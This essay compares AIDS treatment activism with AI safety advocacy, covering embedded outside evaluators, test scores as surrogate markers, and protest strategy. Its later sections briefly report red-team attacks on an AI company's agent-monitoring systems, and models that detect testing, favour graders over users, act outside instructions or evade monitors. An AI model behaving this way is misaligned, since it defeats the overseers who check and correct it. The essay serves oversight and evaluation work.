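The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. He found that the agency decided sooner on drugs for diseases that had wealthy patient organisations and more press coverage. In later work, he and his colleagues found that reviews sped up when the FDA had more staff, whether taxpayers or companies funded the staff. Together, these results suggest that publicity led the FDA to review particular drugs sooner, while more money for staff sped up reviews of all drugs.

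AIDS drugs had been among the FDA's priorities from the start. The agency approved AZT in under four months, before ACT UP's first demonstration, and ddI in about six months, a year before the fees began. In 1996 it approved the protease inhibitor indinavir in six weeks. Demonstrators who accused the agency in 1988 of withholding lifesaving drugs were therefore mostly wrong about drugs against HIV, because no company had another good one to submit. They had a stronger case over ganciclovir, which prevented blindness from cytomegalovirus. Doctors had been giving it to patients for years, but the FDA wanted a controlled trial. Activists protested, Anthony Fauci took their side, and the agency approved the drug in June 1989.

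### Judging the five main changes

**Parallel track** is the activists' clearest success. Since the 1970s, the NCI had been sending some experimental cancer drugs to doctors for patients outside trials, but Jim Eigo's group turned that sort of exception into a general programme that would run beside a trial. No powerful lobby was asking for it. Fauci endorsed the idea on his own authority about a year after they proposed it.

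Fauci played a large part in the change, because pressure alone did not move every official. Activists attacked Ellen Cooper at the FDA as fiercely as they attacked him, and some called her the "Ice Queen". She understood their argument and still rejected it, while Fauci told the *Washington Post* in 1989 that "much of their criticism was absolutely valid". He also had more to gain than Cooper, since his trials were short of patients and she was not running any. The benefit to patients was modest because the drugs they got early were weak.

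**Broader trials.** The activists had the weakest claim to these ideas, because cancer researchers and government statisticians already held them. Community research also had a precedent in the NCI's funding of cancer trials in ordinary doctors' practices. But the statisticians had no way to make investigators listen. The two *New England Journal* articles came seventeen months after the activists handed out their agenda and seven years after Feinstein's paper on pragmatic trials. Some of the seven-year delay had nothing to do with activists, because NIAID's trials network was only two years old in 1989. A fair guess is that the activists brought the change forward by a few years.

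**Accelerated approval.** Responsibility is most evenly divided here. San Francisco activists proposed conditional approval, but the FDA already accepted surrogate markers for some other diseases, and drug companies stood to make money sooner. Kessler wanted the rule and had the authority to issue it. Without activists, he might well have produced something similar a few years later, probably for cancer drugs. AIDS activists gave him a reason to hurry and made sure the advisory committee heard in person from patients who said they would accept the risk.

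The report by Gregg Gonsalves and Mark Harrington led unusually directly to the law reorganising the NIH, but its passage also depended on Bill Clinton's election and willing staff in the Office of AIDS Research.

It is harder to say whether the law improved research. In May 1994 Bernard Fields, a Harvard microbiologist, argued in *Nature* that scientists should turn back to basic research because "our best hunches have not paid off". The NIH's director agreed. William Paul, the new head of the office the activists had strengthened, called the article "our marching orders". That August he said he would move money from the ACTG's trials to laboratory work. Activists on both coasts supported the shift, and Donald Abrams complained that the basic scientists had the activists in the palms of their hands.

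Less than two years later, drugs based on one of those hunches, blocking the protease enzyme, began to cut the death rate. The drugs depended on basic research into what the enzyme did, but scientists had done that research in the 1980s, under the old arrangements.

Several companies were already working on protease inhibitors in 1990, two years before Gonsalves and Harrington read the grants, so the activists did not start that research. They may have affected companies' willingness to invest, but the effect could have gone either way, because accelerated approval promised earlier sales while demands for free drugs and lower prices made AIDS drugs less attractive. When Hoffmann-La Roche delayed its tat inhibitor in 1991, activists suspected that the company, which had already given ddC to more than 3,000 people, wanted to avoid paying for another free programme. The activists had more influence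 on how protease inhibitors were tested, through Spencer Cox's part in the ritonavir trial.

| Change | Who proposed it first | Who else wanted it | Did it follow the pressure? | Did it help patients? | Activists' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel track | ACT UP New York, extending older exceptions | Fauci | Yes, within about a year | Modestly: more than 20,000 people got ddI early | Large |
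| Broader trials | Statisticians and cancer researchers | Community doctors, ethicists | Yes, within 17 months | Yes, but women and minorities gained slowly | Large on speed, small on ideas |
| Accelerated approval | San Francisco activists, adapting FDA practice | Kessler, drug companies, the White House | Yes, within about two years | Little with ddC, much more with later drugs | Shared |
| NIH reorganisation | TAG | Kennedy, Clinton, NIH staff, laboratory scientists | Yes, within a year | No clear effect by 1996 | Large on the law, unproven on research |
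| Protease inhibitors | Drug company scientists | Everyone | No, the work came first | Enormously | Small on invention, moderate on testing and approval |

The table shows that the activists had less influence on the change that helped patients most than on any of the others.

### The fall in deaths

Death certificates give HIV as the underlying cause of this many American deaths:

| Year | Deaths | Change from the year before |
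|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 37,267 | |
| 1994 | 42,114 | +13% |
| 1995 | 43,115 | +2% |
| 1996 | 31,130 | −28% |
| 1997 | 16,516 | −47% |
| 1998 | 13,426 | −19% |

AIDS deaths kept rising for eight years after ACT UP's first demonstration. Parallel track, broader trials and the early approvals of ddI and ddC were all in place by 1993 and did not reverse the trend, though deaths might have risen faster without them.

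Most of the fall in deaths came from drug combinations that included a protease inhibitor. Frank Palella, a physician at Northwestern University, and his colleagues followed 1,255 patients whose CD4 counts had dropped below 100. Their death rate fell from 29.4 per 100 patients a year in 1995 to 8.8 by the spring of 1997, and those on the strongest combinations did best. Deaths also fell because doctors had got better at preventing pneumonia and other infections, partly through trials that community groups had started. And fewer Americans had caught HIV in the late 1980s than a few years before, so deaths would probably have levelled off in the mid-1990s anyway. Neither of these changes explains why deaths fell by two thirds in three years.

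The speed at which deaths fell allows a rough estimate of the effect of a delay. About 26,600 fewer Americans died of AIDS in 1997 than in 1995, or about 2,200 fewer a month. If the same drugs had arrived six months later, perhaps 13,000 more would have died.

Accelerated approval did bring some drugs forward. The FDA used markers to approve 3TC, another relative of AZT, in November 1995, and indinavir the following March. ACTG 320, the trial that proved the value of combining them, did not finish until early 1997. If the agency had waited for it, patients would have gotten both drugs about a year later.

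Accelerated approval plausibly saved thousands of lives, but probably fewer than a full year's worth of deaths, about 27,000. Ritonavir had already passed a trial that counted deaths, so patients would still have had one strong protease inhibitor without accelerated approval, though many could not tolerate its side effects. Companies might also have started such trials sooner, as Abbott did, if they had known they needed evidence on deaths. The activists can claim part of the lives saved by accelerated approval. They deserve less credit for the rest of the fall in deaths, which depended on chemists finding drugs that worked.

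### What made the movement possible

Epstein largely attributes the movement's influence to advantages its members already had: gay organisations, education, money, and some years of fairly good health after a positive test. Some people in gay communities were also doctors or scientists who could translate between activists and researchers. Researchers also needed willing patients for their trials.

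The list comes from one movement in one country. In his review "AIDS and Objectivity" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997), Eric Feldman complained that the book treats "AIDS activists" as a unified group and contains almost nothing about other countries. A list drawn from a single success also cannot show which items were necessary, though other patients' movements give some idea of which were.

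**Haemophilia.** The closest comparison is with people with haemophilia who caught HIV from contaminated blood products. They also had years of health after infection, and researchers could have used them in trials, but they organised late. There were only eight or ten thousand of them, spread across the country. Jonathan Wadleigh, a founder of their main activist group, said that someone with haemophilia would be lucky to meet one other in a lifetime. He found his regional haemophilia foundation doing little, so he went to ACT UP Boston, where he was often the only straight person in the room. He then started a treatment newsletter and fought rules that kept people with signs of liver disease, including many with haemophilia, out of trials. His experience suggests that a patient charity is a poor substitute for a community whose members already know each other.

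**Breast cancer.** American women with breast cancer had support groups, education, money and the example of the feminist health movement. The National Breast Cancer Coalition helped persuade Congress to put $210 million into research through the Defense Department's 1993 budget, and patients later got to vote on which projects to fund. Yet the same advantages helped other advocates win access to bone marrow transplants, a treatment that did great harm.

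Matthews and Iltis think the difference lay in how the advocates got what they wanted. AIDS activists bargained with an agency that also had to protect the trials. Breast cancer patients sued their insurers one by one, and judges decided each case on the evidence available at the time, with no one in court responsible for getting the trials finished.

Mayer adds that many doctors were on the wrong side too. Researchers had reputations at stake, hospitals had transplant beds to fill, and one unit marketed the treatment by saying that a dying mother would want her children to know she had done everything she could. Doctors also showed patients a small randomised trial that seemed to support transplants, but the researcher turned out to have falsified it. Patients' willingness to join a trial is a source of influence only while the trial is the main way to get the treatment, and trials were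 no longer the main way to get a transplant.

Zackie Achmat and ten other activists founded South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign in December 1998. Most of its members were black and poor. They had little of the money or schooling that helped ACT UP New York, but they had experience of the struggle against apartheid, support from the trade unions and good lawyers. The group's aims also differed from ACT UP's because the drugs already worked. It did not need a seat on a research committee, and the government did not need its members as trial subjects.

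It relied instead on the constitution, which guarantees a right to health care. The courts ordered the government to offer pregnant women drugs to protect their babies from HIV. President Thabo Mbeki's government still resisted wider treatment, so in 2003 the group marched on parliament, began a campaign of civil disobedience and leaked an official report showing that treatment would save money on hospital care. That August the cabinet agreed to provide the drugs in public clinics. This is a stronger case for activism by the four questions than anything in the American table, because the drugs were available and the main obstacle was a government that refused to use them.

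**The Abigail Alliance.** In the early 2000s, relatives of American cancer patients who had died without getting experimental drugs formed a group named after Abigail Burroughs, the founder's daughter. They wanted companies to be free to sell a drug after Phase I to patients with no other options, much as ACT UP had demanded in 1988, and they sued the FDA for violating dying patients' rights. Opponents of regulation supported them, they appeared on national television, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headed "FDA to Patients: Drop Dead".

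A federal appeals court ruled against the Alliance in 2007. The group had money and publicity, but bereaved relatives could not offer to join a trial or threaten to leave one, so researchers had little reason to bargain with them. Many AIDS activists had learned to doubt their own demands after a few years of meeting with statisticians, but the group did not. Mayer writes that it considered the idea of real uncertainty about an untested drug "simply an absurdity". In 2018 libertarian campaigners won much of what the Alliance had wanted when Congress passed a "right to try" law that lets patients ask companies for such drugs without the FDA's permission. Few patients have received any, because the law does not oblige companies to supply them.

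## Which of these steps AI safety advocates can copy

### Who the advocates are

AI safety advocates believe that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, for example if people lose control of a very capable system. They want more research and stronger rules to prevent it. Some work at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Others work for nonprofits that test the systems or propose laws, and a smaller number organise street protests. Most of the research they say is neglected is about alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended, and about catching systems that pursue other goals.

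Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of the AI research published between 2017 and 2022. That estimate is old and leaves out unpublished company research. Funding has also grown since then. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in outside evaluation of AI models, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Safety research is unfinished, but with such wealthy backers it isn't undone science in the sense of research that funders neglect.

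AI safety advocates have usually looked for lessons in movements other than AIDS activism. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes campaigners who want to borrow from the climate movement. Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch of the protest group PauseAI, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade. *Building models, building capacity* (Sendak, Young and colleagues, 2025) does cite AIDS activism as a precedent for involving the public in machine learning, but it is about software that predicts who might catch HIV. The claim that ACT UP's methods would work against the risk of an AI catastrophe therefore still needs testing, and some of the steps transfer much better than others.

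### Learning the subject

Most AIDS activists started as novices, whereas AI safety advocacy began among experts. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) traces it to a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and a set of principles written two years later at Asilomar, California, and signed by several thousand AI researchers. AI safety advocates include many people who can argue with a company's scientists, but few who can claim to speak for the public.

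The newer protest groups are more like the AIDS activists who started as novices. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI volunteer who works in IT automation wrote that they had never done advocacy before and felt unsuited to it. With little effort, such volunteers could write a glossary like Mark Harrington's and a list of questions like the one Project Inform suggested asking about a reported treatment. For a claim that a model is safe, the questions might be who ran the test, on which version of the model, whether the model could tell that it was being tested, and what the company left out of the report.

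Some technical people doubt that this would work. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI evaluations, told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the problem, citing arguments over data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks these doubters underestimate the public. The history of AIDS activism supports her on how much motivated laypeople can learn, though most ACT UP members never learned that much.

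A harder obstacle is that some campaigners don't want the research to succeed yet. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a post to the effective altruism movement, a PauseAI campaigner argues that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after companies stop making their models more capable. In a comment on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of PauseAI's conference, a reader worried that learning to build advanced AI safely would speed up its arrival. ACT UP could bargain with Anthony Fauci because both sides wanted his trials to find good drugs. Campaigners who think the research itself does harm can ask researchers to stop, but they can't offer them better experiments.

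### Testing from outside

Doctors in San Francisco could run the pentamidine trial because they already had the patients and the drug was in use. The most capable AI models, however, are held by the companies that built them. Outsiders can study a model freely if its developer publishes it in full. Otherwise, they need the company's permission or can study only what it sells to the public.

The best-known outside tester is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working inside those companies. METR also reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. This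 work resembles the community trials at their best, because the tester examined something already in daily use instead of waiting for a perfect study.

The weakness is that evaluators depend on the company. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up a policy in June 2026 that had interfered with researchers. That was a good outcome, but Anthropic could impose another such policy. Michael Callen's group could test pentamidine without Fauci's support, but evaluators could not test unreleased models if every company turned them away.

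### Seats inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had received this access. Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but may not reveal what was removed.

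Being inside soon proved valuable. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. After more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and about fifteen interviews, METR published its own assessment on 5 November. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

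METR also wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even a narrowly defined category of permitted redactions can include the evidence that matters most. But readers know about these redactions because METR had the right to describe them, so that right is worth copying into every agreement.

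OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November. The terms for Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, show how the two companies' arrangements differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Roughly what the company's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and records, chosen for the assessment |
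| Redactions | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| What employees tell the evaluator | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to its agreement with OpenAI. The other three assessors are METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He also says, and the table supports him, that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman,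 OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September.

Neither company has given outsiders a role like the one AIDS activists won in 1990, when they gained a place on the committees that chose the trials. Embedded evaluators examine what a company has done and report on it. They have no vote on which model it trains next, how it divides its researchers between safety and other work, or when it releases a product. Their role is closer to that of a trial's monitoring board, but a board can recommend stopping a trial and expect the investigators to listen. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

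The evaluators are also specialists, with no mandate from the public. *AI Literacy* (2026) concludes that ways for ordinary people to take part in governing AI exist but remain marginal. Sendak and colleagues describe a small example from Louisiana, where a team building software to identify people at risk of HIV consulted two groups of twelve community members. The members objected to reducing a person's risk to one number, and wanted someone they trusted to discuss it with them. Several earlier teams had built similar tools with help from doctors but hardly any patients. Unlike those teams, the Louisiana team was working under a federal initiative that requires community involvement. Advocates could ask for the same condition on the new money for evaluating AI, so that people outside the field help choose what evaluators look for.

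Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the whole arrangement. He argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them are socially close to people at the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given them. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges goes too far when he says that such a plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has already published a figure less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own. He is right to worry about revocation, though. In the AIDS case, the NIH's yearly estimate of what AIDS research needs, which the 1993 law requires, has outlasted dozens of advisory committees that officials could close.

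### Allies and laws

ACT UP needed allies such as Susan Ellenberg and David Byar, who agreed with part of its case and had the standing to act on it. AI safety advocates have many more allies on the inside. Transformer credits safety researchers at the companies with winning large shares of computing power for alignment work, and in September 2026 several heads of leading companies called for slower development. But an ally inside a company is weaker than one inside a government agency, because a rival may gain from whatever the company gives up. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but disbanded the team less than a year later.

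Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch told Transformer that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good guys and bad guys, even though all of them are in the same race. AIDS activists heard a similar warning when they took money from Burroughs Wellcome, but TAG later asked for stricter drug tests than the industry wanted. A fair test of an AI safety group with ties to a company is whether it ever makes a similar demand.

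Laws would reduce the need for trust. Three proposals to regulate the most capable AI were before members of Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Congress has passed none of them. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Gyges says is missing, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

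Embedded evaluators can help draft legislation, much as TAG's report on the NIH gave Senator Ted Kennedy the basis for an amendment. The heads of METR and Apollo have both spoken in the Senate. Evaluators may help most by listing what they asked to see but couldn't, since legislators could turn that list into a legal right of access.

State officials have already influenced an AI company through their power to withhold legal permission. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to change its corporate structure, and Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that they obtained in return. The most important requires directors, when they make decisions about safety and security, to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Like Burroughs Wellcome's price cut, the concessions came when the company had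 something to lose.

### What the companies need

Patients had a strong position because NIAID could not run its trials without them. No group of AI safety advocates is in that position.

| What the institution needs | AIDS research, 1987 to 1996 | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People to take part | Patients, who could stay away, drop out or break the rules | Customers, who are too numerous and scattered to bargain |
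| Skilled staff | Researchers, few of them activists | Researchers, many of them worried about safety |
| Permission | FDA approval for every drug | No general federal licence, but some state and local consents |
| A reputation for honesty | Investigators wanted patients' trust | Companies want outside evaluators to vouch for them |
| Political support | Conservatives and drug companies also wanted faster approval | Some politicians want limits, and a rich lobby opposes them |

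Staff at AI companies have the most to withhold. A safety researcher who refuses to work on a model hurts the company somewhat, and a whole team that refuses hurts it much more. But this influence is probably shrinking. METR guesses that about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is due to AI itself, and if models do more of the research, a company needs its staff less. Staff who would use this influence have reason to do so soon, and to agree beforehand on what would make them act.

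Evaluators can refuse to lend a company their names. A company that invites METR in gains credibility, and would lose some if METR left and explained why. This works only if evaluators don't need the company's money and the company can't replace them with a more compliant firm. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. The new money could weaken this position by creating a market of firms that compete for AI companies' business. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluators have no settled standards or funding system. Before that market grows, the main evaluation groups could agree on minimum terms, including the right to describe redactions.

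Towns can refuse to host a data centre. But residents who object to the noise or their electricity bills may be satisfied by a quieter building or a cheaper tariff, neither of which makes AI models safer.

### Asking for delay

Most AIDS activists wanted experimental drugs sooner and were willing to take the risk themselves. According to WETA, ACT UP said in 1988 that it was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", only to work faster. Many AI safety advocates instead want a delay, because the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Their position is closer to Ellen Cooper's at the FDA than to ACT UP's.

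Drug companies and conservatives backed AIDS activists' call for faster drug approval, but the delays AI safety advocates seek cost AI companies money. In August 2025, a network of political funds called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour rapid AI development. Its backers included Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Many of the advocates' natural allies want limits on AI for other reasons, which makes a coalition harder to hold together.

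TAG's failed campaign for a large trial of saquinavir is the nearest AIDS precedent for a campaign to pause AI. It lost partly because TAG had no supply of the drug to offer the people who would have to wait. Advocates of a pause face a similar objection from anyone who hopes that AI will cure a disease or make it easier to earn a living. A narrower request, such as delaying the most dangerous capabilities but not medical uses, would answer part of that objection.

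AI safety advocates also have a different moral standing. ACT UP could say that the people asking to take a risk were the ones who would suffer if it went wrong. Everyone would suffer in an AI catastrophe, so AI safety advocates have as much right to speak about it as anyone, but no special right. They also cannot protest with cardboard tombstones as AIDS activists did, because the worst AI harms are forecasts. Social Change Lab's article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes scattered protests over harms that had already happened, and gives the example of Robert Williams, a black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The article credits activists angry about his arrest with forcing cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, months before the arrest, so checking whether a change came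 after the pressure is as useful here as it was for the FDA.

Advocates can now point to some visible failures. In 2026 journalists reported a series of cases in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. These cases are evidence that companies do not fully control their systems, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe is. John James's calculation about AZT, which assumed the drug worked better than it did, shows the danger of a precise forecast. An advocate who gives a date and a mechanism, and says what would prove the forecast wrong, can recover from a mistake more easily than one who predicts only a large number of deaths.

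### Test scores and the CD4 count

Companies and evaluators judge a model's safety largely by testing, for example, whether it will deceive a user or help someone make a weapon. A test score is a surrogate marker, a stand-in for the outcome people care about, which is whether the model does serious harm when many people use it. The CD4 count shows several ways such a marker can mislead.

The arithmetic is the first difficulty. Suppose that a model passes a test n times in a row without one failure. By the one-in-twenty convention, the highest failure rate that this result leaves open is about 3 ÷ n, because a model with that rate would still get through n runs cleanly about 5 percent of the time:

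(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05

| Illustrative clean test runs | Failure rate still possible | Failures possible in a million real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A thousand failures in a million tasks may be tolerable if a failure is a rude answer, but not if it is an agent copying itself out of the company's control. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Unlike HIV in a drug trial, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. According to Apollo Research, its earlier work with OpenAI found that this awareness affects how a model behaves. Other work with OpenAI found that, during one kind of training, models could increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of users' requests.

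Interleukin-2 is a closer warning than AZT because it raised patients' CD4 counts without making them healthier. A developer can similarly raise a model's safety score by training it on questions like those in the test, but the behaviour the score once measured may not change. Evaluators should therefore keep some tests secret from the people who train the model and be suspicious of unusually large improvements on the known ones.

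Timing is another problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, so requiring a good score at release would come too late to catch problems during those months.

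To check the scores as researchers checked viral load, evaluators would have to compare them with how often models misbehave in actual use, across several companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a small first step, a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. AIDS researchers could compare viral load with deaths, but evaluators can't wait for AI catastrophes, so they would have to compare scores with lesser failures, such as an agent evading its monitor. They would be checking one marker against another, as the FDA often did with cancer drugs. That is better than not checking at all, as long as nobody calls the result proof of safety.

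A bad score on a safety test deserves more weight than a good one. If a model helps plan an attack during a test, it is capable of doing so, but a refusal may only mean that the tester asked the wrong way. Before accepting a good score as grounds for release, advocates could ask for three terms that AIDS activists lacked in 1991: the company names the behaviour in use that would show the test was wrong, evaluators already have access to the records that would reveal that behaviour, and permission to release the model lapses when the company changes it substantially.

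### Protest and negotiation

The case for working inside government and AI companies is that it has produced results. Transformer lists President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act, all of which owed something to advocates in those positions. But these gains proved vulnerable. President Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the European Union moved to water down and delay its law. A report by Social Change Lab called most AI safety advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". When officials make a concession out of public view, they can withdraw it without much notice because few voters know it existed.

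Protest groups are trying to supply the public energy. PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, which is more confrontational, opposes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. Late that year OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by someone said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned violence.

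These groups are far smaller than ACT UP was at its height. The protest at PauseAI's 2026 conference was well organised and good for solidarity but attracted little outside attention. Holly Elmore, who directs the American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* reported that PauseAI had money only until October 2026. Local chapters mostly run themselves, which should help them survive if the central organisation runs short of money.

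In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warns advocates against building a popular movement at all, because they couldn't control it. He expects simple slogans to take it over and careful organisations to be hurt by their association with cranks. Rogers replies that a confrontational wing can help moderates as well as hurt them. Social Change Lab found that road blockades by the British group Insulate Britain were unpopular, but raised the profile of home insulation so much that moderate groups were able to win policy changes. Rogers agrees that violence can bring a whole movement down.

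The AIDS record supports combining protest with negotiation, as ACT UP did when it followed its 1988 demonstration at the FDA with a short list of demands that officials could meet. AI safety advocates have both protesters and negotiators, but they work in separate organisations with different goals. METR cannot lead a march against a company while using that company's laptops, and PauseAI's main demand is a treaty, which no company could sign.

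Protesters and evaluators could still help one another without merging. Protesters could adopt a demand that a named person has the power to grant and that evaluators could later check. For example, they could now demand that Altman give evaluators at OpenAI the access he promised in September. A crowd outside the building can draw more attention to the pledge than Apollo can, and Apollo and METR could report whether he had kept it. If OpenAI agreed, PauseAI would have gained much less than it wants, as ACT UP did when it got a "nickel when we needed a dollar", and it would have to tell its members so.

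Broadening the AI safety movement could split it, as happened to ACT UP. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs and unfairness could lead the public to care about the larger danger, and quotes an organiser who says that people with those worries can believe in "Skynet" too. In New York, the members who wanted to talk about housing and health care were right about much that the drug specialists ignored. A coalition of AI groups would do better to agree on one shared demand, such as the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators, than to ask each group to adopt the others' fears.

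### Does the comparison flatter the advocates?

Sceptics can object that AI safety advocates are borrowing the moral authority of people who were dying. Most of the advocates are healthy and educated, and some are well paid by the companies they criticise. ACT UP's negotiators were also mostly educated men whom officials found easy to deal with, but many of them had the virus. The objection is a good reason to avoid ACT UP's rhetoric, especially calling researchers murderers for building something that has not killed anyone. It is a weaker reason to ignore ACT UP's methods, because a glossary or a committee seat works the same way for a healthy person.

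The comparison may also lead AI safety advocates to overestimate what activism can achieve. Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, accepts that climate campaigners helped to get money into renewable energy, but thinks alignment research is much harder to speed up because progress is harder to measure, money is less of an obstacle, and the systems keep changing. He also worries that advocates who turn to activism would lose a culture that values seeing the situation clearly. AIDS activists who learned statistics often became more careful about their claims, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had spent years arguing with statisticians.

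His point about speed fits the AIDS history, in which activists did more to change how researchers tested drugs than to invent new ones. AI safety advocates have made a similar start on testing, with evaluators inside two of the leading companies.
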